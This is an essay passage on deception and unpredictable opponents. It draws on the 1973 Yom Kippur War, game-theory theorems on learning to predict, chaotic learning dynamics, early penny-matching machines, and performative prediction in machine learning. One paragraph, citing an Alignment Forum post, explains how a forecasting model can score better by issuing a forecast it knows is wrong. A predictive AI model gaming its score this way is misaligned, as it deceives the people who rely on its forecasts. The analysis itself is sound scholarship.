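A harmless party would have behaved the same way on those ninety-nine occasions, so the record's likelihood ratio is 1. The record accurately shows how the opponent behaves when little is at stake, but it can't distinguish an honest party from one that is waiting for higher stakes. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes get large. He also suggested that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. One reason could be that a government with good satellites relies more on what they show.

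The argument for waiting is weaker if the deceiver expects to lose the resource anyway, for example because an agent may die or a code may change. Axelrod noted that if this risk is the same every year, a long peace with few important events is a reason to use the resource on less important ones. *When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) treats a related problem in computer security, where the defender deceives the attacker with techniques that cost money and may lose their effect over time. In its model, the defender chooses which deception to use and when, taking into account how the attacker's beliefs change in response.

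### Egypt's exercise in 1973

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and for the next six years Israeli and Egyptian troops faced each other across the Suez Canal. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked together. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) reconstructs what Israeli leaders saw before the attack, drawing on the report of Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission.

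The Israelis believed that Egypt and Syria would not go to war until they could control the skies, which they could not do before about 1975. Recent events had supported this model of the enemy, later known as "the concept". According to an unnamed account annotated on the web-commenting service Hypothesis, the intelligence officer Arieh Shalev reminded the prime minister that his service had been right about a war scare in May, and again judged the risk of war to be low.

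In late September, Israeli military intelligence was watching a large Egyptian exercise called Tahrir 41, due to last until 7 October. Egypt had held exercises before, but on 29 September analysts noticed that whole divisions were manoeuvring, that the army had stockpiled more ammunition than anyone had yet reported, and that its field communications were better than a routine exercise required. On 1 October, observation posts along the canal reported that Egyptian troops were clearing minefields on the approaches, building roads, preparing crossing areas and bringing up pontoon bridges.

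Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still interpreted the troops as part of the exercise. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, at first agreed about Egypt, but he had already changed his mind about Syria. On 26 September he had learned that Syria was massing its anti-aircraft missiles at the front instead of around Damascus. Thirty-one batteries covered the Golan, up from one in January, and Dayan could find no harmless explanation. In Bayesian terms, the deployment had a high likelihood ratio, because if Syria had feared an Israeli attack, it would presumably have wanted the missiles near its capital.

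The exercise gave the Egyptian build-up a harmless explanation that the Syrian one lacked. Egypt reportedly also took other measures that are almost as easy for an army about to attack as for one that is not. According to yom-kippur-1973.info, an anonymous website and so a weak source, the Egyptian media announced on 4 October that Egypt had demobilised 20,000 reservists. The site also describes soldiers swimming, fishing and eating oranges beside the canal on the morning of the attack.

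Egypt could not fake everything so easily, because its army needed real bridges and ammunition at the canal. On 4 October, aerial photographs showed an unprecedented build-up, and reports came in that Soviet aircraft were evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. Ben-Zvi writes that this news finally convinced Dayan, who said the next morning that the exercise was a cover for an attack. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also obtained a warning that war would begin at sunset on 6 October. But the prime minister, Golda Meir, did not authorise a large-scale mobilisation until less than five hours before the fighting started at 2 p.m. that day.

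### Why the warning failed

Historians disagree about how much deception contributed to this failure. The usual account, given for example in Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), is that Egypt and Syria deceived Israel successfully and that Israeli intelligence clung to its concept despite having enough evidence to reject it. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions that explanation, which it traces to the five members of the Agranat Commission. BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* argues that the military leadership was as culpable as the intelligence corps for missing a change in President Sadat's strategy.

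Ben-Zvi argues that Israel's leaders had understood the enemy's intentions by 5 October but underestimated its capabilities. They mobilised late because they expected the regular army and air force to hold both fronts while the reserves assembled. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, similarly argues that British and American analysts understood that Sadat might fight a limited war to regain land and honour, but did not think his army was capable of it.

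Much of the evidence behind this low opinion was accurate when Israel collected it. In 1971 and 1972, the Egyptian general staff itself doubted that it could fight without adequate air defences. Then Soviet arms deliveries resumed in early 1973, and the staff planned a crossing that would stay within range of its anti-aircraft missiles, so it no longer needed control of the skies. The old assessments were genuine, but they misled Israel because Egypt's plans had since changed.

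The late mobilisation can't show which mistake mattered more. Rezk cites the historian Avi Shlaim's formula, in which perceived threat equals estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. A low estimate of either makes the perceived threat small, so Israel's leaders would have mobilised late whether they doubted that Egypt would attack or that it could attack effectively. Accounts also differ on when the Mossad's warning came. Ben-Zvi places it early on 5 October, but in other accounts the agency's director received it from his spy in London only that night. If the later time is right, Israel's leaders had less reason to be certain on the 5th than Ben-Zvi suggests.

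The Egyptian deception is even harder to assess. *Strategic Deception in 1973 War* describes an operation intended to prevent Israel from striking first or reinforcing the canal, but says its planning remains unclear for lack of archival sources. Some writers think deception played a minor part in Egypt's plans, while others consider it highly skilled. Dayan recognised the danger from Syria eight days before the danger from Egypt. An effective Egyptian cover story may explain the delay, but he also had Israeli villages to worry about on the Golan and none on the canal, so the delay doesn't show how much the deception achieved.

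### Instruments that mislead

Physicists also work with misleading evidence. If a satellite sensor drifts or a thermometer reads two degrees too high, a model fitted to the readings contains the error too. Such faults can persist for years, and physicists may be no better than intelligence officers at noticing them.

A double agent may pass every test and then lie when a decision is important enough. A faulty thermometer reads two degrees too high no matter how much depends on the temperature. Some instruments do fail at important moments, such as a wind gauge that breaks in a hurricane, but the force of the wind breaks the gauge whether or not anything is at stake. An engineer can find its breaking point in a wind tunnel beforehand.

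Unlike instrument error, deception can also be aimed at the weakest point in a model. An opponent who learns that a planner dismisses troop movements during exercises has a reason to attack during an exercise. In weather forecasting, a lack of wind observations over part of the Pacific doesn't make storms more likely there.

### How far counter-deception helps

A planner who responds to deception by believing the opposite of every suspicious report is still predictable. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) includes a model in which each player scouts the other's plan and can use decoys to corrupt the scouting. In this model, a player whose decoys usually work does best to let them show the true plan some of the time.

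Suppose a commander is equally likely to attack from the east or the west. The enemy's scouts believe his decoys three times in four and otherwise report the true direction. If the decoys always point the wrong way, the reports are correct only a quarter of the time, so the enemy can reverse them and be right 75% of the time. If a third of the decoys the scouts believe point the right way, the reports are correct with probability ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, and the enemy learns nothing from them.

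In card games with hidden information, players can limit the damage from bluffs they cannot detect. Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, perhaps as a bluff. If the opponent calls half the time, a bluff wins $100 as often as it loses $100, so bluffing gains nothing on average. This calculation requires known stakes and a known set of possible hands, but Israel's leaders in 1973 had no agreed estimate of the harm from a false alarm or a missed attack. A country that mobilises for half of its neighbour's exercises also gives the neighbour an easy way to exhaust it.

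Sometimes the stakes can be changed instead. Axelrod observed that if a treaty divides a troop withdrawal into stages of similar importance, neither side reaches a point where breaking it suddenly becomes much more rewarding. He did not think suspicion alone could solve the problem. The sociologist Erving Goffman had written that when the stakes are high enough, it may seem that nothing ought to be trusted, and Axelrod replied that something has to be trusted even then.

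Independent sources help most when the deceiver would have to corrupt each one separately. If two reports each have a likelihood ratio of 5 and come from unconnected sources, together they multiply the odds by 25. If the second source is repeating the first, they multiply the odds by only 5, and if the deceiver controls both, they may not change the odds at all. Counting sources without tracing where they got their information can therefore lead to overconfidence.

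In 1973, Britain and the United States could have checked Israel's judgment independently. Rezk reports that a young British colonel predicted an Egyptian attack, but that a general in the Defence Intelligence Staff dismissed it because the Israelis insisted that their defences on the canal were impregnable. Weeks after the war began, Ray Cline, who headed the US State Department's intelligence bureau, said that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis who brainwashed themselves".

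## Opponents who learn

Much of Israel's low opinion of the Egyptian army was accurate in 1971 but out of date by 1973. An opponent who learns can make a record of his behavior out of date without faking any of it. Suppose the naval staff beats off three raids with the same screen of destroyers. Each raid lets the staff observe how the commander attacks the screen and lets him observe how it works. If he learns from the three raids, his fourth will differ because of the same encounters that the staff is using as data.

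The staff could try to model how the commander learns, but the staff is learning too. If it rearranges the screen after each raid, the commander has something new to learn. In *Understanding Strategic Learning through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling* (2008), the economist H. Peyton Young describes this as the basic difficulty of learning in games, since each player's learning complicates what all the others have to learn. He and the statistician Dean Foster had already proved that in some very simple games the difficulty never goes away, even for perfectly rational players.

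### Matching pennies for prizes

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) begins with a game of matching pennies played for a dollar a round. Both players know that the only equilibrium is for each to flip a fair coin, so each can play rationally and still predict the other's strategy, though not how the other's coin will land.

Foster and Young then replace the dollars with prizes. Player A wants the coins to match, and player B wants them to differ.

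| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A shows tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A and B play once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for one. Suppose for now that they care only about the current day. In Foster and Young's example, B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending on heads. A predicts tails and, wanting to match, shows tails. But if B predicts A well, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. No pair of fixed moves suits both players, so if both make definite choices, at least one of their predictions must fail.

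Both can be right only if at least one of them randomises. A rational player randomises only when both moves are worth exactly the same to her, because otherwise she would take the better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B values the coke at 1 and the chips at 1.2, and that buying either prize for A costs her 1. If she expects A to show heads with probability *h*, showing heads is worth 1.2(1 − *h*) − *h* to her and showing tails is worth *h* − (1 − *h*). These are equal only when *h* is 11/21, or about 52.4%. She will always show heads if her forecast is 52% and always show tails if it is 53%.

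Her forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and what has happened since. Each day has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^10, or about a million, possible ten-day histories, and at most that many possible forecasts for day eleven. Her tastes could have put the critical value anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that one of those forecasts equals it exactly is zero. Her tastes also give her no reason to move her forecast towards that value, since A doesn't know them and she can't infer anything about A from them. The same reasoning applies to A and to every other day, so on any given day at least one of them is predicting badly. Foster and Young credit James Jordan with first using this kind of argument, in 1993, for players who don't look ahead.

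### What the theorem requires

Players who look ahead might sacrifice a few prizes to see how the other reacts, or spend months looking for a complicated pattern. Foster and Young proved that such players can still fail to learn to predict each other. Their theorem covers two-person zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their moves. They add a small random amount to each payoff, once, before play begins, and let each player see only his own payoffs. If both players are perfectly rational and learn only from the actions they observe, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to equilibrium.

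"Learning to predict" has an exact meaning here. In a game with two moves, let *p*(*t*) be a player's forecast of the probability that the opponent will show heads on day *t*, and let *q*(*t*) be the probability with which the opponent actually chooses heads. The player learns to predict if the mean-square error goes to zero as the number of days *T* grows:

[(*p*(1) − *q*(1))² + … + (*p*(*T*) − *q*(*T*))²] / *T* → 0

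This standard is lenient because it compares the forecast with the opponent's intention, so the player doesn't have to guess how a coin will fall. It also allows mistakes if they become rare enough. A player who is completely wrong on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but otherwise right, has made eleven mistakes by day 1,024 and has an average error of about 0.01. But a player who forecasts 50% every day, against an opponent who has always settled on one face, has an average error of ¼ however long they play.

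To prove the theorem, Foster and Young suppose that both players predict well and derive a contradiction. Each player can guarantee an expected gain of roughly zero by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so two good predictors cannot expect to gain much more than zero. If either were almost certain to choose one face, the other would foresee it and expect a large gain. Both must therefore keep randomising for many days in a row, which requires them to be exactly indifferent between their moves, and this happens for almost no payoffs.

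The theorem requires the random amounts to be small, so a staff that knew the enemy's payoffs almost perfectly could still be in this position. The theorem does not apply to a staff with a spy in the commander's headquarters, because that staff has evidence other than his actions. It also does not rule out that one side may predict well while the other fails. Foster and Young prove a weaker result for games outside the main class. If the random amounts come from a normal distribution, there is some chance, possibly a tiny one, that prediction will fail in this way in any finite game.

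The proof depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. A real player may not notice, or care about, the difference between a move worth 0.034 and one worth 0.060, and may choose either. Such a player can randomise without being exactly indifferent, so the proof no longer applies. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this sense. They hold a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, test it often against his recent actions, and adopt a new one when it fails.

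### A grain of truth

Eight years before Foster and Young's paper, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved a result that seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, they considered players who begin a repeated game with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. They proved that such players will eventually predict each other's play accurately and reach an equilibrium, provided that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent has chosen.

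A player can learn how its opponent behaves even if it starts by giving the truth a very small probability. Suppose B always copies A's previous move, but A gives this only a 1% chance and is 99% sure that B tosses a fair coin. Each time B's move matches A's previous one, the odds in favour of copying double, because a copier always matches and a coin matches only half the time. After ten days the odds have gone from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of 91%, and after twenty days A is practically certain. But if A had started by giving copying a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero, and A would have kept attributing the pattern to luck.

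Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed why rational players may have trouble meeting this condition. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a sense he defines and each plays optimally given those beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. In a draft from a year earlier, Nachbar explained that he was arguing against the idea that cautious beliefs are enough for players to learn to predict each other. Economists would have liked to show this because Kalai and Lehrer's result would then explain how equilibrium comes about.

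Foster and Young illustrate Nachbar's point with the prize game. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and thinks the bias could be anything from 0 to 1. A watches B for a while, estimates that she shows heads 55% of the time, and works out that his best move is heads. He then shows heads for certain, and later, when his estimate has shifted, he shows tails for certain. A coin with a fixed bias doesn't switch like this, so A's best response to his own beliefs is a strategy that B ruled out at the start. The same is true of B's best response and A's beliefs.

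Adding more strategies to the beliefs doesn't reliably help, because the best response to the enlarged set may also lie outside it. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised this result by proving that, for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs can be learnable, consistent and diverse at once. The theorems of Kalai and Lehrer and of Foster and Young are therefore compatible. In the prize game, the grain of truth must be missing for almost all payoffs, because otherwise the players would learn to predict each other.

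A planner's prior beliefs are the range of simulated opponents that the plan is tested against. If that range includes the real opponent's way of playing, the planner will quickly identify it from further encounters. Otherwise, the planner will learn only which of the wrong models fits best.

Foster and Young also consider beliefs that are in a sense the best possible. At every moment, a player with these beliefs correctly works out how likely each kind of opponent is, given everything that has happened so far. The player's forecasts can be right about the population of possible opponents and still wrong about the actual one. If half of the possible Bs would now certainly show heads and the other half would certainly show tails, the correct forecast is a 50% chance of heads, which is far off for every B.

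### Learning that turns chaotic

Foster and Young's players reason perfectly. Much simpler learners can also be hard to predict, for a reason closer to the one that limits weather forecasts. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, let two simulated players learn rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement. Each player uses a move more often when it does better than that player's average and less often when it does worse:

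rate of change of a move's frequency = frequency × (the move's payoff − the average payoff)

If one player favours rock, the other drifts towards paper. The first then drifts towards scissors, and the second towards rock. The only equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time, but these learners keep circling it without getting closer.

Sato and his colleagues varied the starting frequencies and the value of a tie. In one set of runs, the first player gained from each tie what the second lost, so the game stayed zero-sum. Both players began by choosing rock half the time. The second split the other half equally between paper and scissors, while the first played paper between 1% and 5% of the time and scissors for the remainder.

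| Value of a tie | 1% paper | 2% paper | 3% paper | 4% paper | 5% paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regular | Regular | Regular | Regular | Regular |
| 0.25 | Chaotic | Chaotic | Chaotic | Regular | Regular |
| 0.50 | Chaotic | Chaotic | Chaotic | Chaotic | Regular |

In the chaotic runs, tiny differences in the starting strategies grow exponentially. When a tie is worth 0.25, a difference of one percentage point in one player's starting strategy can determine whether play repeats a pattern. The players' long-term average payoffs matched the equilibrium in every run, but their payoffs varied more from moment to moment in the chaotic ones.

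Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in equilibrium or in chaos, because a player cannot improve by extrapolating in either case. If a learner's play followed a regular cycle, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate would notice and exploit it. The conjecture is about smarter players than the simulated ones, which could not extrapolate at all.

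Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case, because it has only three moves and is symmetric. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011, final version 2013), Galla and Farmer randomly generated games with 50 moves for each player. Their players also learned by reinforcement, using a rule that experimental economists have found reasonably approximates how people learn. Galla and Farmer varied how far the players' interests conflicted, from zero-sum games to games in which one player's payoffs were unrelated to the other's. They also varied how quickly the players forgot past payoffs. If memory fades by 1% a round, for example, a payoff from a hundred rounds ago still has 37% of its original weight.

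Learning usually settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. When payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, the players' strategies usually cycled or moved chaotically instead. The most complicated chaos appeared when memories were long and interests were only partly opposed, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why. In some runs, a player almost never used a particular move for a long time and then suddenly used it heavily.

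Chaos of this kind can make past data nearly useless. One way to forecast an opponent is to find an earlier moment when both sides were behaving as they are now and see what happened next. If a match has to be within a tenth of the range on every variable that matters, roughly one moment in ten will match with one variable, one in 100,000 with five, and one in 10^20 with twenty. The strategies in Galla and Farmer's games had 98 independent variables, although the chaos often involved fewer. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past data.

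*Coupled Replicator Equations* also reports cycles and chaos in a version of the rock-paper-scissors model in which players' memories fade. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reproduces Galla and Farmer's result for two players and finds that complicated dynamics become more likely as the number of players grows, which matters for a staff facing an alliance or several rival groups.

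These simulations are better evidence that assuming equilibrium is dangerous than they are of how real opponents behave. Galla and Farmer think people may well learn at rates near or inside the chaotic region, but most of the experiments behind that view used games with few moves. Their results also suggest that conflicts in which one side's loss is always the other's gain are the least prone to chaos if both sides forget quickly. Wars are rarely like that, because there are usually some outcomes that both sides want to avoid.

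The simulated players also follow a fixed learning rule, which doesn't change in response to forecasts. An analyst who knew the rule and the players' current strategies could predict their play for a while, as meteorologists do with the atmosphere, so chaotic learning makes an opponent about as hard to predict as the weather. Foster and Young's problem is harder because the forecaster is one of the players, and acting on the forecast gives the opponent something new to react to.

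### What an outside observer can predict

Foster and Young stress that the players have trouble predicting, while an observer may find regularities in their average behaviour. Their example is fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent will show heads as often in future as in the past, and chooses the best response. In matching pennies, the long-run shares of heads and tails under this rule approach one half, as in equilibrium.

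The players themselves can do this without learning to predict. Suppose both begin with heads and repeat their last move whenever the record is tied. The player who wants to match then shows heads for 3 days, tails for 10, and heads for 18, and the runs keep getting longer. His opponent's forecast drifts towards 50%, even though he shows the same face for weeks at a time. An observer could predict both the averages and most of the daily moves, but if either player acted on those predictions, the runs would end.

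Averages are enough for some purposes. An insurer who covers hundreds of shipowners against raids may need only the yearly number of losses, not the location of the next raid. The naval staff needs to know about particular raids, and it is also one of the players. Even the insurer has to be careful, because shipowners may change their routes once they see the premiums.

### Machines that matched pennies

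Unlike the players in Foster and Young's theorem, real people also make mistakes in reasoning. They find it hard to be random, so a learner may find patterns in their play. Sato and colleagues concluded from the website of the World Rock-Paper-Scissors Society that its members don't use the equilibrium strategy. Members instead try to read the other player and provoke predictable responses.

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines to exploit such patterns in matching pennies. In his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, David Hagelbarger wrote that he was interested in computers that could adjust to a changing environment, which might help telephone companies serve customers whose needs changed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. In a memo quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon called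 his machine's approach closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to John von Neumann's. Poe had written about the psychology of the game in a story, while von Neumann had analysed it mathematically.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. Each sorted the state of play into eight situations, according to whether a player had won or lost the last two rounds and whether that player had switched faces in between. Hagelbarger's machine tracked its own play and, for each situation, kept a running count of whether repeating its last move or switching would have won. It capped the count at three in either direction so that old evidence faded. It followed the count if it had won both of its last two rounds in that situation, followed it three times out of four if it had won one, and chose at random if it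 had lost both. Shannon's machine tracked the human's play. If the person had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise, it chose at random.

The best-known score from these machines comes from a match between Hagelbarger's and Shannon's. Hagelbarger reported that an umpire machine connected the two for several thousand games, and that Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, Shannon's machine won all ten 200-round games, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. They also wrote a program that searches the opponent's whole history for longer patterns. It beat Hagelbarger's machine by an average of 112.6 to 87.4 and Shannon's by an average of 113.7 to 86.3.

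The evidence about human players is thinner. Breazu and colleagues tried their program on a few people and say it usually won, but they give no scores because the results depended heavily on the person and were too few to mean much. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) calls an online version of Shannon's game very difficult to beat, but this is only a blogger's impression. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) presents a program that keeps updating its model of the human player. So people probably leave patterns in this game, but these sources don't establish how large the patterns are or how long they last once a player knows a machine is looking for them.

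The matches between machines show that learning itself produces a pattern. A player who knows Shannon's rule can keep a record of the eight situations and tell when the machine is about to bet on a repetition. The player then wins for certain by doing the opposite. The machine's record for that situation now holds two different actions, so it chooses at random the next time, and the player wins half of those rounds. By repeating the latest action in those rounds, the player also sets up the next certain win. Half the rounds are certain wins and half are even bets, so the player wins three rounds in four. Against an opponent who tossed a coin every round, the player could do no better than break even.

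## Opponents who anticipate the simulation

Anyone who knows the rule Shannon's machine follows can start beating it within a few rounds, without first learning from losses. An opponent who knows how a planner thinks has the same advantage, even if the two have never met.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern used a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story to argue that the idea of perfect foresight is self-contradictory. Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) quotes the passage. As Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent, he sees his enemy Moriarty at the station. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty foresees this, he will go to Canterbury too, and Holmes should stay on the train.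 Moriarty can foresee that as well, and the reasoning continues without end, with each step reversing the answer.

Morgenstern returned to the chase with John von Neumann in their 1944 book on game theory. According to Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018), they drew up a table of payoffs for Moriarty and gave him a probability of going to Dover. Suppose that catching Holmes at either station is worth 100 to Moriarty, that losing him at Canterbury is worth 0 because he is still in England, and that letting him escape through Dover is worth −50. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *m*, his expected payoff is 150*m* − 50 when Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100*m* when Holmes gets off early. The two are equal when *m* is 0.6, so Holmes then gains nothing by guessing what Moriarty will do. The same calculation for Holmes gives a 0.4 probability of going to Dover. With these probabilities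 they meet 48% of the time, and either man could announce his odds in advance without helping the other.

Holmes's forecast that Moriarty will go to Dover is a reflexive prediction, one that changes the behaviour it predicts once the people it concerns know or guess it. Moriarty has to guess the forecast, but in other cases the forecaster publishes it, or the opponent sees only that someone is running a simulation and reacts to that.

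### When a published forecast comes true

Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate that followed. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon, in a separate paper that year, showed that a public forecast can influence people and still be right. Their proofs assume that people's reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in what people do.

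Suppose a health agency forecasts the share of a town that will catch influenza. The higher the forecast, the more people stay at home. If the agency announces a share *p*, the share who actually fall ill is 0.30 − 0.5*p*, or zero if that would be negative. Without an announcement, 30% would fall ill. Announcing 30% cuts the share to 15%, so the forecast is wrong. But if the agency announces 20%, exactly 20% fall ill.

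The agency can find this figure by solving *p* = 0.30 − 0.5*p*. It is called a fixed point because announcing it produces an actual share equal to the announcement. A fixed point must exist if the reaction is continuous, meaning that the actual share changes without jumps as the announcement rises from 0% to 100%. The actual share can't be below the announcement at 0% or above it at 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

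An agency that doesn't know the formula could announce the previous year's result each year, hoping to get closer to the right figure. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. The table compares the town above with one whose residents are more nervous, where the actual share is 0.60 − 2*p*, or zero if that is negative.

| Year | Calm town: announced, then actual | Nervous town: announced, then actual |
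|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, then 15% | 30%, then 0% |
| 2 | 15%, then 22.5% | 0%, then 60% |
| 3 | 22.5%, then 18.75% | 60%, then 0% |
| 4 | 18.75%, then 20.6% | 0%, then 60% |

The forecast error halves every year in the calm town, but in the nervous town the forecasts swing between 0% and 60% forever, even though a forecast of 20% would have been correct there too.

Some reactions to forecasts are not continuous. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave an electoral example in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), a paper mainly about individuals. Suppose a candidate would get 53% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but 5% of the voters support him only while he seems to be losing. If a pollster announces any figure above 50%, those voters desert him and he gets 48%. If the pollster announces 50% or less, they stay and he gets 53%, so every possible forecast is wrong.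 If only 2% of the voters felt this way, a forecast of 51% would come true. Scriven thought such jumps quite plausible in real elections, because 50% is where the predicted winner changes.

Economies can also lack a correct public forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even otherwise well-behaved model economies may have no statistically correct prediction, unless predictions use only a very narrow class of data.

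### Why an enemy is different

Unlike the townspeople, the enemy commander cares whether the forecast is right. If the naval staff announces that he will attack from the east, he attacks from the west, and vice versa. So both announcements are wrong, and there is no intermediate announcement that could be a fixed point. The ranking of likely attacks that Brown and Cox described failed in the same way when the attacker could read it.

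A probabilistic forecast can do better. Suppose the staff announces the probability *p* of an attack from the east and stations its ships on the more likely side, tossing a coin if *p* is exactly ½. If *p* is anything else, the commander can work out where the ships are and attack the other side, which makes the forecast wrong. The forecast can be correct only if *p* is ½ and the commander also tosses a coin, as in matching pennies. If one side of the harbour were worth more than the other, the correct probability would differ from ½, as it did for Moriarty.

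Scriven objected that people can falsify forecasts about probabilities too. If a forecaster says that someone will make a certain choice *r*% of the time, that person can make it (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. This doesn't work at 50%, where the two figures are the same, but the commander could still falsify the forecast by attacking from the east 70% of the time. The staff would eventually notice and station more ships there, so a commander who wants to sink ships would keep to 50%, but one who cares more about embarrassing the forecasters might not.

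The forecast is also nearly useless for deciding where to station the ships. Perdomo shows that this is a general weakness of forecasts that remain correct after they are published. He proved that a forecaster who can randomise can always find forecasts that match the outcomes on average, under any of a wide range of statistical checks, even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. With *n* observations, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. This answers the old question of whether correct public forecasts are possible, but Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

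Suppose depositors take forecasts so literally that the chance of a run on a bank always equals the announced chance. A forecaster who announces 50% for every bank is right, because half of them suffer runs, but nobody can tell from the forecasts which half. A forecaster who announces 0% is also right, because no runs occur. By the usual measure, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, 50% is the least accurate announcement possible and 0% is perfect. The bank can choose the better forecast because its depositors go along with either one, whereas the commander won't stay in port just because the staff has forecast a peaceful Thursday.

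### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study the same feedback under the name performative prediction. For example, a hospital's model may predict that a patient will develop heart disease, and the treatment she then receives makes the disease less likely. The hospital's next model learns from data that the previous one helped produce.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its current mathematical form. Let D(*θ*) stand for the data that arise when people use a model with settings *θ*, and let Risk(*θ*′, D(*θ*)) be the average error of a model *θ*′ on those data. A model *θ*\* is performatively stable if

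*θ*\* minimises Risk(*θ*′, D(*θ*\*)) over all possible *θ*′

If developers deploy a stable model, collect the resulting data and retrain, they get the same model. In the influenza example, the stable forecast is 20%.

Repeated retraining is what the agency did when it announced last year's result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the condition under which it must converge to a single stable point:

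*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. A large *γ* means error rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones, and a large *β* means small changes in the model or the data can greatly change the slope of the error function. If the agency measures error by half the squared difference, *γ* and *β* are both 1, so retraining must converge if *ε* is below 1. Retraining converges in the calm town, where *ε* is 0.5, but fails in the nervous town, where *ε* is 2.

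A forecaster can improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict, so a stable model doesn't always score best. Suppose the agency's penalty for each resident is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, with illness counted as 1 and health as 0. In the calm town, announcing 20% leads to an average penalty of 0.16. Announcing 27.5% frightens more people, so only 16.25% fall ill and the average penalty drops to about 0.149. The agency therefore scores better with a forecast it knows is wrong. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the general point that proper scoring rules, which reward honesty when a forecast can't affect the outcome, can reward dishonest forecasts when it can.

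A stable model can be close to the most accurate one or as far from it as possible. *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which every stable model is close to the best one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available whenever *ε* lies between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*. The convergence condition still holds in that range, so developers who kept retraining would steadily approach the worst model, and further retraining would not move them away from it.

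*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to competing learners whose models jointly influence the data each one sees. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps, whose recommendations together determine how long a journey takes. The apps are in a stable equilibrium if retraining on the current traffic would leave every app's model unchanged. They are in a Nash equilibrium if no app could do better by changing its model, even after allowing for how the change would redirect drivers. Narang and colleagues show that retraining and similar methods find stable equilibria efficiently under mild assumptions. They consider Nash equilibria arguably more informative, but can find them efficiently only in games with a special structure.

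All these results assume that D is fixed, meaning that people respond the same way every time to a given model or set of models. A forecaster can then learn how they react by trying different models. The theory suits patients and drivers, who have little reason to care about the forecaster, but a commander who saw the staff testing his reactions could change how he reacts.

### Stock-market patterns after publication

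Investors have a strong reason to act on published forecasts, and the effect can be seen in stock prices. Finance researchers have found many variables that seem to predict which shares will do well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 of them past the period originally studied. Portfolios built on these variables earned 26% less between the end of that period and publication, and 58% less after publication.

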